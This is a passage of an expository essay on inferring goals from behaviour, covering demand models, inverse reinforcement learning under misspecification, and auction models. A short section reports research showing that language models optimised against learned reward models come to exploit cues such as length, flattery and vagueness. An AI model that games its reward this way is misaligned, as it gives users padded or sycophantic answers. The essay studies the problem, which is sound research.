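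Pathak and Shi found similar evidence in Boston, where they tested forecasts of how families would choose schools after a reform. The structural choice models had a mixed record at first, mainly because of errors in predicting applicants' characteristics. When given the actual applicants, the models outperformed a simpler ad hoc method. Refitting them to the new choices didn't significantly improve their accuracy, as one would expect if the original estimates had captured preferences that the reform didn't change.

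### What markets must have in common

Economists often have no data on individuals, only each product's share of sales in a number of markets. The simple logit then becomes

$$\log Y_j - \log Y_0 = \beta x_j - \alpha p_j + \xi_j,$$

where $Y_0$ is the share of people who choose none of the products, $x_j$ describes product $j$ and $p_j$ is its price. The last term, $\xi_j$, is the product's unexplained appeal in that market. It takes whatever value makes the equation hold, so the model reproduces every observed share exactly, and the perfect fit is no evidence that the model is right.

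Suppose that in each of two towns the bus fare is \$2, half the commuters take the bus, and $\alpha = 1$. If the model leaves out the product description, $\xi$ must be 2 in both towns. If the fare rises to \$3, the log-odds of taking the bus fall to −1 and the model forecasts that 27% of commuters will take it. Say this is correct for the first town, but in the second, half the commuters have no car and the other half would never take a bus, so the share stays at 50%. The model has to make the same forecast for both towns because nothing in the data distinguishes them.

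To rule out such pairs, demand models make an assumption that Chen calls latent homogeneity: the same rule converts every market's shares under one set of prices and products into its shares under another. Markets may start from different levels, but two markets with the same prices, products and shares today must respond identically to every possible change. People within a market can differ a great deal, as they do in a mixed logit. However, the mix of people cannot differ between markets in ways the data don't record.

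Chen proves that this assumption is necessary for determining each market's own response from data of this kind. If two markets can look the same in the data but react differently, any calculation from that data will be wrong for at least one of them. Economists who study mergers, for example, want forecasts for a particular market because they believe that markets differ, but to get them they have to assume that most of the hidden differences don't exist. They could use an average instead, but the average share in the two towns after the fare rise is 38%, which is wrong for both. They could also report a range of possible responses, or collect data on individuals who face different prices within the same market. For example, charging some of the second town's commuters \$3 would show that they don't react.

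A weaker assumption is sometimes enough. If the rule for how demand responds to price changes is the same across markets, but the rule for product changes is not, some version of the model can still forecast the effects of new prices correctly. Finding that version requires price variation unrelated to the products' other characteristics and a fairly restrictive formula for demand.

Chen argues that a restrictive formula can help, even though one caused the red bus problem. Chen starts from the view that latent homogeneity is at best approximately true. Under a very flexible model, even a small departure from it can leave many rules that fit unlimited data about equally well but give very different forecasts. A restrictive formula is less likely to be close to the truth, but it excludes most of these rules beforehand, and researchers can then use the data to choose among the rest. Chen finds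 this reassuring because economists habitually take their formulas from theory. I think the reassurance depends on how good the theory is, since the simple logit also excludes alternatives, including the one in which red-bus passengers switch to the blue bus.

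## Can goals be inferred from a person's behaviour over time?

Some actions, such as taking the bus to work, bring most of their benefit the same morning, while others bring it much later. A student who revises every evening before an exam may dislike doing it, but an analyst who looked at each evening separately would conclude that she enjoys revising. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to avoid this mistake by inferring a reward function, a numerical description of what someone wants, from a whole sequence of actions. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced the problem in 2000.

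Some engineers use inverse reinforcement learning only to copy an expert's skill, and then it hardly matters whether the inferred rewards match the expert's real aims. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, are mainly concerned with using it to find out what a person wants. Steinhardt and Owain Evans had the same concern in their essay *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a sequel to Steinhardt's essay on latent variables. Russell and others had proposed the method as a way for AI systems to learn human values, and Steinhardt and Evans thought it promising but full of pitfalls.

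### From actions to rewards

When a driver parks a car, the state $s$ is the car's position and speed, and an action $a$ is a turn of the wheel or a press on a pedal. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to the new state $s'$. The reward function $R$ assigns a number to each step, and the driver cares about the total, $\sum_t \gamma^t R_t$, where the discount rate $\gamma$ (at most 1) makes later rewards count for less. A policy specifies which action she takes in each state, or the probability of each action.

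The analyst observes the states and actions, usually assumes that he knows $T$ and $\gamma$, and wants $R$. For this he needs a behavioural model, a rule that links rewards to actions. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total reward from taking action $a$ now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The simplest behavioural model, optimality, assumes that people always take the action with the highest $Q^*$. Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes:

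$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}.$$

This is the logit formula with future rewards included. A large $\beta$ means few mistakes, and $\beta = 0$ means choosing at random. A third common model, maximal causal entropy, assumes people get a bonus for varying their actions.

Steinhardt and Evans write the inference with Bayes' rule:

$$P(R \mid s_{0:n}, a_{0:n}) \propto P(R) \prod_{i=0}^{n} P(a_i \mid s_i, R).$$

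The analyst starts with a prior probability for each possible reward function and multiplies it by the probability that the behavioural model gives each observed action under that reward function. If the model is systematically wrong, every further action can shift the estimate in the same wrong direction, and the analyst becomes more confident as the data grow.

Even the list of actions can depend on contested assumptions. In one of their examples, somebody attacks an airline pilot, who hits back by reflex. Software that labels actions in video would have to determine whether the blow is a choice that shows what he values, but the video doesn't record what went on in his head.

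### Alice waits until the last day

Steinhardt and Evans simulated an analyst watching Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Each day she can work, with an immediate penalty of 1, or wait, with no immediate penalty. Working finishes the task and later brings a reward $R$, less a tiny amount for each day of delay. The analyst knows the penalties and wants to infer $R$. Alice waits for eight days and works on the ninth.

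A perfectly rational Alice would do the task on the first day if $R$ were above 1, and would never do it otherwise. The first behavioural model was Boltzmann rationality with an unknown amount of noise. After Alice had waited six days, this model made the analyst very confident that $R$ was below 1, meaning that she didn't care enough about the task to do it.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why the confidence is so high. Suppose that, with the model's noise, an Alice who doesn't care has a 95% chance of waiting each day. An Alice who does care loses almost nothing by putting the work off until tomorrow, so under this model her two options are nearly equal in value and she waits about half the time. The probability of six waits in a row is then 74% if she doesn't care and 1.6% if she does. An analyst who began with even odds would be 98% sure that she doesn't care.

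When Alice finally did the work, the estimate of $R$ jumped back to roughly its level before the first day. According to Steinhardt and Evans, the model now accounted for the whole sequence with a high level of noise. After nine days, the analyst had learnt almost nothing about how much Alice valued the task.

Their other model also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides a reward that is $d$ days away by $1 + kd$. Suppose that $k = 1$, that $R = 2.6$, and that the reward arrives the day after the work. Ignoring the tiny penalty for delay, Alice sees her options like this:

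| Plan | Value to Alice today |
|---|---|
| Work today | $-1 + 2.6/2 = 0.30$ |
| Work tomorrow | $-1/2 + 2.6/3 = 0.37$ |
| Work in two days | $-1/3 + 2.6/4 = 0.32$ |
| Never work | 0 |

She decides to work tomorrow. The next day the table looks the same, so she puts it off again. On the ninth day her only options are to work that day or never, and she works. Discounting with a constant $\gamma$ can't produce this pattern, because it shrinks all of tomorrow's plan by the same factor, so any plan worth carrying out is worth carrying out today.

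An Alice who values the task at more than twice its cost can therefore behave exactly as the simulated one did. With the wider model, the analyst never became confident that Alice didn't care, because that model included the bias Steinhardt and Evans had in mind. A real Alice might have waited because she was busy, had forgotten the task or was hoping for an extension, and a model that left out her actual reason could go wrong in the same way.

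### Ninety-nine dull days

Alice's rewards were hard to infer because the model of her planning was wrong. Long plans can make goals hard to infer even when the model is nearly right. Suppose someone does dull work for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. An analyst who thinks she enjoys dull work will predict more of it every day and be right 99% of the time. An analyst who understands her goal will be right every day if he also knows exactly how she pursues it, but if small mistakes about that make him wrong on two days, he scores 98%. Choosing between the two analysts by predictive accuracy would then favour the one who is wrong about her goal.

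Scoring the probabilities instead of counting correct answers doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the believer in dull work gives dull work a 99% chance every day, and she does it on 99 of the 100 days. The total log-loss is $-99\log 0.99 - \log 0.01 = 5.6$. A forecaster who knows her goal must give her actual actions more than about 94.6% probability on average to beat this, so one who gives them only 94% each day would lose despite knowing why she works.

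The mistake becomes visible when a shortcut to the goal appears. The analyst who thought she liked the work predicts that she will carry on, but she takes the shortcut at once. The shortcut is an intervention on her options, and nothing like it occurred during the 99 days.

One could object that real behaviour is richer than this. Someone studying for an exam reads a textbook differently from someone who enjoys reading textbooks. The student skips chapters that won't come up, for instance, so knowing her goal should improve many small predictions. Steinhardt and Evans call this objection reasonable, but they reply with an example from language modelling. Linguists hold that sentences have a tree structure, and researchers expected models with this structure built in to predict text better. Simple models that predicted each word from the previous few words were more accurate, because the structure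 mattered only in uncommon cases. The essay dates from early 2017, before the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Transformers have no grammar built in either, but they use context from far back in a text, which the simple models ignored. So the comparison is still evidence against building a theory into a predictor, but it no longer shows that the best predictors can ignore long-range structure.

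The available data make long plans even harder to see. Much of the data consists of snapshots of many people, which don't show what each person does over time. If a candidate's support rises by two points between polls of different voters, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her while 4% left. Similarly, one day's records of a thousand people don't show who is halfway through which plan. Internet companies follow individuals for years, but mostly online. Their logs might show a student reading course notes every night, but not the exam she was studying for.

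### Bob goes on smoking

In the examples of Alice and the dull work, a bad account of someone's goals eventually leads to a bad prediction. In Steinhardt and Evans's last example, it may never do so. Bob has smoked for years and would continue even if a treatment existed that reliably cured the habit, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or believes he would start again whatever he did. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour correctly in a wide range of circumstances, including ones that have never arisen. But it doesn't follow that he values it, and Steinhardt and Evans think an AI assistant shouldn't offer him cigarettes at random moments.

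People draw on their own experience of addiction to decide whether Bob values something or is addicted to it. Steinhardt and Evans doubt that anyone can easily turn this experience into a formal assumption about a model. They conclude that standard methods would miss Bob's values even with unlimited data from random counterfactual situations.

A reader of the essay replied that this rests on a confusion, because Bob really does prefer to smoke and also believes that he prefers not to. On this view, we call some of our preferences "not endorsed" because we dislike what they reveal about us. The mistake is to assume that people's preferences match their beliefs about them, and the method has no hidden true value to miss. This is a fair criticism of talk about a "true self", but the assistant still has to act on either Bob's preference or his belief about it, and a perfect forecast of his smoking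 doesn't determine which.

### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the right goals

Bob's case is an example of a general problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner turns rewards into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and limitations. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. The paper assumes that the observer already knows $\pi$ completely and can predict every action, so further observation of the person cannot help.

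Without assumptions about the planner, *any* reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner always turns the one into the other. Here are three pairs that would fit Alice, or anyone else:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces her actual behaviour whatever the rewards are.
- She gets a reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does in each situation and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
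- She gets a reward of −1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't rule out these silly explanations in the usual way, by preferring simpler ones. They measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. We can produce the policy from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the rewards, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the three silly pairs consists of the policy plus a few short instructions, so they are about as simple as a compatible pair can be. The account we would find reasonable must also identify which of Alice's actions were mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be more complex.

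A related difficulty is that reversing both a person's goal and the way they plan for it can leave the predicted behaviour unchanged. If Alice's behaviour fits "Alice wants to finish the task and is bad at starting", it also fits "Alice wants to avoid finishing, and plans so as to get the opposite of what she wants". The second account takes only a few more symbols to write down, so a preference for simplicity gives little protection against getting her goals exactly backwards.

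Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is partly informal because it assumes a "reasonable" programming language, a term with no agreed definition. Program length depends on the language, and one could invent a language in which the true account of Alice is a single character. The conclusion still seems hard to escape, since such a language would already contain the answer.

They propose adding "normative assumptions", which are claims about people's rewards or planners that can't be deduced from behaviour. People seem to share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Steinhardt and Evans mention one candidate, which is that a person's choices may reflect her values better after she has thought for a long time, consulted experts or tried out the options. If so, predicting what Bob would choose after such reflection would be enough to learn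 what he values. The assumption is plausible, but no record of Bob's choices could confirm it, and turning it into a practical algorithm is also hard.

### Which mistakes does the method survive?

In practice analysts do assume a planner, so it matters how accurate that assumption must be. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, writes that misspecification may be manageable if a mostly accurate behavioural model gives mostly accurate rewards, but the problem may be insurmountable in practice if a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the rewards.

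In 2023, Skalse and Abate worked out exact answers for the standard behavioural models, assuming finitely many states and actions and unlimited data. The person's real behavioural model is $g$ and the analyst's is $f$, so the analyst infers a reward function $R_H$ for which $f(R_H) = g(R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward function. They ask whether $R_H$ is guaranteed to rank all policies in the same order as $R^*$, or at least to have the same best policies.

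If an analyst models a person as Boltzmann-rational, assuming the wrong noise level doesn't change the inferred ranking of policies. For example, if the person's $\beta$ is 2 and the analyst assumes 1, he infers rewards twice as large as the real ones, and doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged. This is the only kind of error that is sure to preserve the full ranking under Boltzmann rationality. The analyst can still identify the best policies under many other errors, whenever the person has some chance of taking every action and is most likely to take the best ones.

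The difference matters when options disappear. Suppose a driver has three routes worth 10, 9 and 0 to her. She takes the best one 90% of the time and otherwise picks any of the three at random, so she takes them 93.3%, 3.3% and 3.3% of the time. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality correctly identifies the best route but infers that she values the other two equally. When roadworks close the best route, he has no reason to expect her to prefer the route worth 9 to the one worth 0.

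The optimality model assumes that the driver never makes mistakes. If the driver takes the worst route by mistake once in a hundred trips, an analyst using this model has to conclude that that route is as good as the best one. Maximal causal entropy, like Boltzmann rationality, preserves the full ranking of routes only if the analyst's error is in the weight placed on varied behaviour.

None of the three models is reliable if the analyst assumes the wrong discount rate or transition function, even if the error is small. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a distance between reward functions that is 0 if they rank all policies alike, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. It proves that if the assumed discount rate or transition function differs from the real one, *however slightly*,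 the distance between the inferred and true reward functions is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. In 2023, using a coarser measure, Skalse and Abate had presumed that an almost correct value would give almost correct rewards, but left the question for later work.

A numerical version of the three-state example shows how this can happen. A courier can go home directly, for a reward of 1, or make a stop on the way. One courier gets 0 for reaching the stop and 2 for the leg home from there. Another gets 90 for reaching the stop and −98 for the leg home. Both have a discount rate of 0.90, so the stop is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ to the first and $90 - 0.9 \times 98 = 1.8$ to the second. They therefore behave identically, and an analyst who assumes a rate of 0.91 must infer the same rewards for both. But at 0.91 the stop is worth 1.82 with the first courier's rewards and 0.82 with the second's,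 so it is better than going home directly only with the first courier's rewards. The rewards the analyst infers will therefore be wrong for one of the couriers.

Skalse and Abate illustrate a change in the transition function with someone moving on a slippery grid. When she steps right, she is equally likely to go straight right, up and right, or down and right. One reward function gives 1 for each of these movements, and another gives −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. Rewards for moving left are the same with the signs reversed. The average reward for stepping right is 1 under both functions, so we can't tell from her behaviour which one she has. On a grid that isn't slippery, the first function favours going right and the second favours going left.

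These results are about guarantees and don't show how often the bad cases occur. The second courier is a strange person, who gets 90 and then loses 98 on a trip whose alternative is worth 1. A smaller error by the analyst would reverse the decision only for someone even stranger. If the analyst assumed a rate of 0.901 instead of 0.91, the rewards would have to be about ten times as extreme. An analyst who could safely assume that all rewards lie between −10 and 10 wouldn't have this problem with either rate. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, but add that the true rewards must then lie within the restriction, which is not easy to ensure.

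They also prove that small errors in the *observed behaviour* can reverse the inferred preferences, for any behavioural model in which actions change smoothly with rewards. A person with a very faint preference for tea might choose it 50.1% of the time, and one with a very faint preference for coffee might choose tea 49.9% of the time. No realistic sample would distinguish them, although their preferences are opposite. Confusing these two people would do little harm, because neither cares much. But the theorem also holds when the reward functions are restricted to some fixed overall size, so it isn't limited to people who are nearly indifferent.

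Hong, Bhatia and Dragan reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2022. They too found that small, specially constructed biases can cause large errors in the inferred rewards, but they also gave conditions under which the error in the rewards is at most proportional to the error in the behavioural model. Skalse and Abate object that this work assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which most real problems don't have, and relies on a technical condition that may not typically hold. They also reject its measure of distance between reward functions, since two functions can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite orders. Neither side's theorems establish how large the errors are for real people. Measuring those errors would take experiments in which the researchers knew the subjects' goals.

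### Optimising a learned reward

Machines often use an inferred reward function as a target to maximise, which causes a further problem even if the function's average error is tiny. Suppose a machine can choose among several plans whose true rewards lie between 0 and 10, and the best familiar plan earns 9. One odd plan, which makes up a thousandth of the data, earns 0, but the learned function gives it 10. If every other estimate is exact, the average error is only $10/1000 = 0.01$, yet the machine picks the odd plan every time and loses 9 points. Optimisation itself causes a distribution shift, because it moves the machine's behaviour towards plans whose rewards the learned function overestimates.

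Fluri, Lang, Skalse and colleagues proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that, for a given distribution of data, a low enough average error guarantees a good policy. In the example, an average error below 0.009 would be low enough, because the odd plan's score would then have to be below 9. But for any fixed level of error, the machine can still end up with a very bad policy under some realistic distributions. If the odd plan made up one ten-thousandth of the data, an average error of only 0.001 would be enough for the same disaster. The paper also shows that similar problems can persist when engineers penalise the machine for moving too far from familiar behaviour, as they often do.

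Developers of language models face this problem when they train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will judge better. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. If the answers people preferred in the data tend to be long, the reward model can predict well by rewarding length, and the language model will learn to pad its answers.

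*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested for such spurious cues using pairs of answers in which one exaggerated a single feature: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Reward models and other models used as judges preferred the exaggerated answer in more than 60% of cases, and their preferences differed from people's in about 40%. Across the five features, the average correlation with human verdicts was slightly negative (−0.12), but with the verdicts of a strong reward model it was clearly positive (0.36). Further training on pairs designed to break this correlation reduced the mismatch with people only from 39.4% to 32.5%. The models' overall score on a standard test stayed about the same, so that test gave little sign of the problem or of the improvement.

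*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered the questions and answers in a standard test of reward models in ways that shouldn't affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing them. Leading reward models became much less accurate, and some did significantly worse than guessing. The researchers then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. This roughly halved the loss of accuracy on one difficult part of the test, and also helped with other kinds of alterations. When they used this reward model to adjust a language model, the resulting answers won up to 59% of comparisons with those produced using an ordinary reward model.

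## Why can two auction models that fit the same bids disagree about a change of rules?

It is easier to infer what people want in auctions than in most situations, because the rules are explicit, every action is a sum of money, and a bidder's aim can be described by one number, her valuation, which is the most she would pay for the item. Economists therefore use structural models of auctions to advise sellers on new rules, as in Steinhardt's example of the timber auctions. But two such models can fit all the past bids equally well and still give opposite predictions about whether a new rule will make or lose money.

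### Sealed bids and open bidding

In a sealed-bid first-price auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what she bid. Bidding her full valuation would leave her with no profit, so she bids less. *Empirical Models of Auctions* (Athey and Haile, 2006) calls this shading. Shading more increases her profit if she wins but makes her more likely to lose. Suppose, in millions of dollars, that the item is worth 0.8 to her and her only rival's bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5. A bid of 0.4 wins 80% of the time and earns 0.4 when it wins, so her average profit is 0.32. Bids of 0.3 and 0.5 both give an average profit of 0.30.

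In an open ascending (English) auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left, and she pays the price at which her last rival dropped out. Her own limit affects whether she wins but not what she pays. If the item is worth 0.8 to her and she drops out at 0.7, she misses a profit whenever her last rival would have stopped at 0.75. Staying in past 0.8 could only win her the item at a loss. So she should bid up to her valuation, whatever she thinks of her rivals. Adams, in *Estimating Auction Models*, imagines a bidder who hires an expert for such an auction and tells him the item is worth \$2,300 to her. He can only advise her to bid up to that amount and stop.

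A seller can also set a reserve price, the lowest price she will accept. If two bidders in an open auction have valuations of 0.8 and 0.3, a reserve of 0.5 raises the price from 0.3 to 0.5. If their valuations are 0.4 and 0.3, the same reserve prevents a sale at 0.3.

### Why past bids are not enough

Suppose a seller has held many sealed-bid auctions, each with two bidders and no reserve price. The bids are independent and uniform on $[0, 0.5]$. The higher bid is on average two thirds of the way up that range, so her revenue averages 0.333. She is now considering an open auction with a reserve of 0.5.

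Lucas's critique applies to the seller's records because bidders shaded their bids in response to the old rule. Under the new rule, they would bid up to their valuations, which she has never seen. If they instead kept bidding as before, nobody would bid above 0.5 and she would sell almost nothing.

If the seller had tried several reserve prices at random in otherwise identical auctions, a regression of prices on reserves would be enough to find the best one, as it was for Marschak's often-changed tax. *Structural Models of Auctions*, a textbook chapter, therefore goes too far when it argues that bidders' adjustments to each reserve mean such a regression could never work. But this seller has never set a reserve or held an open auction, so she has no data for that regression.

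### From bids to valuations

The structural approach is to work out the valuations first. For a long time this meant solving for the equilibrium, the set of bidding strategies in which each bidder does the best she can given what the others do. *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First-price Auctions* (Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong, 2000) showed how to avoid that step. The recorded bids show the competition each bidder faced, so an analyst can find the valuation that would make a given bid the best reply to it.

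Let $G(b)$ be the share of bids below $b$ and $g(b)$ its derivative, the density of bids at $b$. There are $N$ bidders whose valuations are independent draws from the same distribution. A bidder with valuation $v$ who bids $b$ wins if all $N-1$ rivals bid less, which has probability $G(b)^{N-1}$. If she is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about her average profit, she maximises

$$(v - b)\,G(b)^{N-1}.$$

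Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives

$$(v-b)(N-1)\,G(b)^{N-2}g(b) = G(b)^{N-1}.$$

The left-hand side is the gain from winning slightly more often, and the right-hand side is the cost of paying slightly more on each win. Dividing both sides by $(N-1)\,G(b)^{N-2}g(b)$ and rearranging gives

$$v = b + \frac{G(b)}{(N-1)\,g(b)}.$$

We can estimate everything on the right from the bids and the number of bidders. The fraction, which is the amount of shading, is large when few rival bids lie close to $b$, because a bidder can then lower her bid without much risk of losing. It shrinks as the number of rivals grows.

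Guerre and his co-authors showed that this identifies the distribution of valuations, even if the analyst doesn't assume that it follows a normal curve or any other particular formula. She still has to assume that bidders are risk-neutral, know their own valuations and correctly anticipate how their rivals bid.

When those assumptions hold, the method works well. *Structural Models of Auctions* simulates 4,000 auctions with five risk-neutral bidders each and recovers a median valuation of 0.499, against a true median of 0.502. Even then, if the old auctions had a reserve price that kept some people out, their records contain nothing about people with valuations below the reserve. *Nonparametric inference on counterfactuals in first-price auctions* (Andreyanov and Franguridi, 2022) therefore gives formulas for the revenue from raising a reserve but not from lowering it.

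### Two forecasts from one set of bids

For the seller's bids, $G(b) = 2b$ and $g(b) = 2$, so $G(b)/g(b) = b$. With two bidders, the formula becomes $v = b + b = 2b$, so a bid of 0.4 came from a valuation of 0.8, and valuations are uniform on $[0, 1]$.

Now suppose the bidders dislike risk, and that a profit of $x$ gives them a utility of $\sqrt{x}$. Such a bidder would rather have a profit of 0.25 for certain than an even chance of 0.5. She maximises $\sqrt{v-b}\;G(b)$, and since $G(b) = 2b$, the best bid satisfies

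$$\frac{1}{2(v-b)} = \frac{1}{b}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = \tfrac{3}{2}\,b.$$

A bid of 0.4 now implies a valuation of only 0.6, and valuations are uniform on $[0, 0.75]$. The bids are the same even though valuations are lower, because bidders shade less, giving up some profit for a better chance of winning.

| Bid | Chance of winning | Risk-neutral bidder, valuation 0.8: average profit | Risk-averse bidder, valuation 0.6: average utility |
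|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.300 | 0.329 |
| 0.4 | 80% | **0.320** | **0.358** |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.300 | 0.316 |

Both models imply that bids are uniform on $[0, 0.5]$, so they have the same likelihood on any sample, including a held-out sample from the old auctions.

Revenue from the open auction with a reserve of 0.5 depends on how often each bidder's valuation is above the reserve. This happens with probability 1/2 in the first model and 1/3 in the second. If only one valuation is above the reserve, the price is 0.5. If both are, the price is the lower valuation, which on average lies a third of the way from 0.5 to the top of the range.

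| Valuations of at least 0.5 | Risk-neutral model: probability, average price | Risk-averse model: probability, average price |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bidder | 1/4, no sale | 4/9, no sale |
| One bidder | 1/2, 0.500 | 4/9, 0.500 |
| Both bidders | 1/4, 0.667 | 1/9, 0.583 |
| Average revenue | **0.417** | **0.287** |

The first model forecasts a gain of 25% over the old 0.333. If the second is true, the seller will lose 14%.

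A better choice of reserve wouldn't fix the plan. For a seller who has no use for an unsold item, the reserve that maximises revenue satisfies $r = (1-F(r))/f(r)$, where $F$ and $f$ are the distribution and density of valuations. This gives 0.5 in the first model and 0.375 in the second. Even with a reserve of 0.375, the open auction would raise only 0.3125 if the bidders are risk-averse, 6% less than the sealed bids did. Risk aversion makes people bid higher in a sealed-bid auction but doesn't change how high they will go in an open one, so changing the format loses revenue that the reserve can't fully recover.

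### Any degree of risk aversion fits

The square root isn't special. Bajari and Hortacsu (2003), in *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?*, work with utility $x^{\theta}$, where $\theta = 1$ means risk neutrality and smaller values mean more risk aversion. When bidders are alike, the same steps as before lead to

$$v_\theta = b + \theta\,\frac{G(b)}{(N-1)\,g(b)} = (1-\theta)\,b + \theta\,v_1.$$

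The inferred valuation is a weighted average of the bid and $v_1$, the valuation at which a risk-neutral bidder would make that bid. Bids are consistent with a model of this kind if the formula assigns higher valuations to higher bids. Whenever $v_1$ rises with the bid, the weighted average does too, so any bids that fit the risk-neutral model fit every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally well. In the example, the seller's plan pays off only if $\theta$ is above about 0.65, and she could not learn whether it is from any number of two-bidder sealed-bid auctions.

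Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Risk Aversion in First-Price Auctions Under Exclusion Restrictions*, prove that the model with risk aversion isn't identified from bids in general and places only weak restrictions on the bids. Campo, Guerre and colleagues (2011), in *Semiparametric Estimation of First-Price Auctions with Risk-Averse Bidders*, address this problem by restricting the utility function to a formula with a few parameters. That can't be enough on its own, because the example already uses such a formula, with a single parameter. Their method also needs differences between the auctions in the data.

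According to Bajari and Hortacsu, people in laboratory auctions tend to bid more than risk-neutral bidders would in equilibrium, and risk aversion is one explanation. They also consider bidders who learn about their rivals from earlier rounds and bidders who make random mistakes, and suggest that some bidders may get a thrill from winning. Each explanation would imply different valuations for the same bids.

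This matters less when there are more bidders. If bidders have square-root utility and bids are uniformly distributed, an analyst who assumes risk neutrality overestimates every valuation by a third with two bidders, but by only 11% with five. Bidders facing four rivals shade their bids less because shading a lot would make them too likely to lose.

### Private or common values?

So far, each bidder has known what the item is worth to her, which economists call private values. With common values, a bidder would revise her valuation if she learnt what her rivals knew. Companies bidding for the right to drill for oil are the usual example, since each has its own geological estimate of the same deposit. Valuations can be similar without being common in this sense. If everybody can see that a house has a fine view, all the valuations go up, but nobody learns anything from a rival's bid.

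Common values create the winner's curse, because the bidder with the highest estimate has probably overestimated. Suppose each estimate is off by some amount between −10 and 10, all equally likely. The highest of two estimates is then too high by 3.3 on average, and the highest of five by 6.7. A sensible bidder lowers her bid to allow for this, and lowers it more when she has more rivals.

An analyst can't easily tell whether a low bid reflects shading for profit or caution about the winner's curse. Laffont and Vuong (1996) showed in *Structural Analysis of Auction Data* that any common values model is observationally equivalent to some private values model, as Haile, Hong and Shum (2004) state the result in *Nonparametric Tests for Common Values in First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions*.

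The reason is a matter of relabelling. In a common values auction, a bidder with estimate $x$ chooses her bid as if the item were worth

$$w(x) = \mathbb{E}[\text{value} \mid \text{her estimate and the highest rival estimate are both } x],$$

because a small change in her bid affects the outcome only when her strongest rival is almost level with her. Now imagine a bidder who simply knows that the item is worth $w(x)$ to her. She faces the same trade-off and submits the same bid, so the two models produce the same data.

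This gives the seller a third model to consider. Suppose the item's value is the same for both bidders and equals the average of two independent estimates, each uniform on $[0,1]$. Then $w(x) = x$, each bidder bids $x/2$, and the bids are again uniform on $[0, 0.5]$. An open auction without a reserve would raise 0.333 on average, the same as in the risk-neutral private values model.

The models make different predictions when the reserve is 0.5. A bidder who alone accepts the reserve learns that her rival's estimate was low. If both bidders stay out when their estimates are below $c$, a lone bidder with estimate $c$ expects her rival's estimate to be $c/2$, so the item is worth $\tfrac{3}{4}c$ to her on average. She is willing to pay 0.5 only if $c$ is at least 2/3. The item then goes unsold with probability 4/9, sells for 0.5 with probability 4/9, and sells for an average of 0.778 with probability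 1/9. Expected revenue is 0.309, a loss of 7%, even though the bidders are risk-neutral, as they are in the model behind the optimistic forecast of 0.417.

### What would separate the models

Haile and colleagues point out that Laffont and Vuong's result leaves out reserve prices that exclude some bidders and changes in the number of bidders, both of which could help tell the models apart. Changes in the number of bidders can also help identify risk aversion.

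Suppose some of the seller's auctions had three bidders, for reasons unrelated to what the items were worth. With a third bidder, risk-neutral people with valuations up to 1 would bid up to 0.667, while risk-averse people with valuations up to 0.75 would bid only up to 0.6. The two models fit the two-bidder auctions equally well but predict different bids in the three-bidder ones, so the seller could check her records to see which was right. This is the main method Guerre and his co-authors proposed in 2009.

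The number of bidders must vary for reasons unrelated to the value of the items. Athey and Haile (2001), in *Identification of Standard Auction Models*, suggest that this could happen if people's costs of taking part vary at random, the seller restricts entry, or an experimenter chooses the number of bidders. In ordinary markets, though, better items often attract more bidders. If the bidders are risk-averse and the three-bidder items are 11% more valuable, the bids on them will run up to 0.667, as in the risk-neutral model. An analyst who assumed that the items were alike would conclude that the bidders were risk-neutral and recommend the change that loses money.

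Bajari and Hortacsu instead assume, as Campo proposed in 2001, that bidders have the same distribution of valuations but differ in their attitudes to risk. Two bidders' median bids must then come from the same valuation, so the gap between those bids gives information about risk aversion. This works only if bidders who usually bid high don't simply value the items more. *Identification and Estimation of Risk Aversion in First-Price Auctions* (2016) deals with items that differ in ways the analyst can't see, using the fact that a hidden advantage tends to raise all the bids in the same auction.

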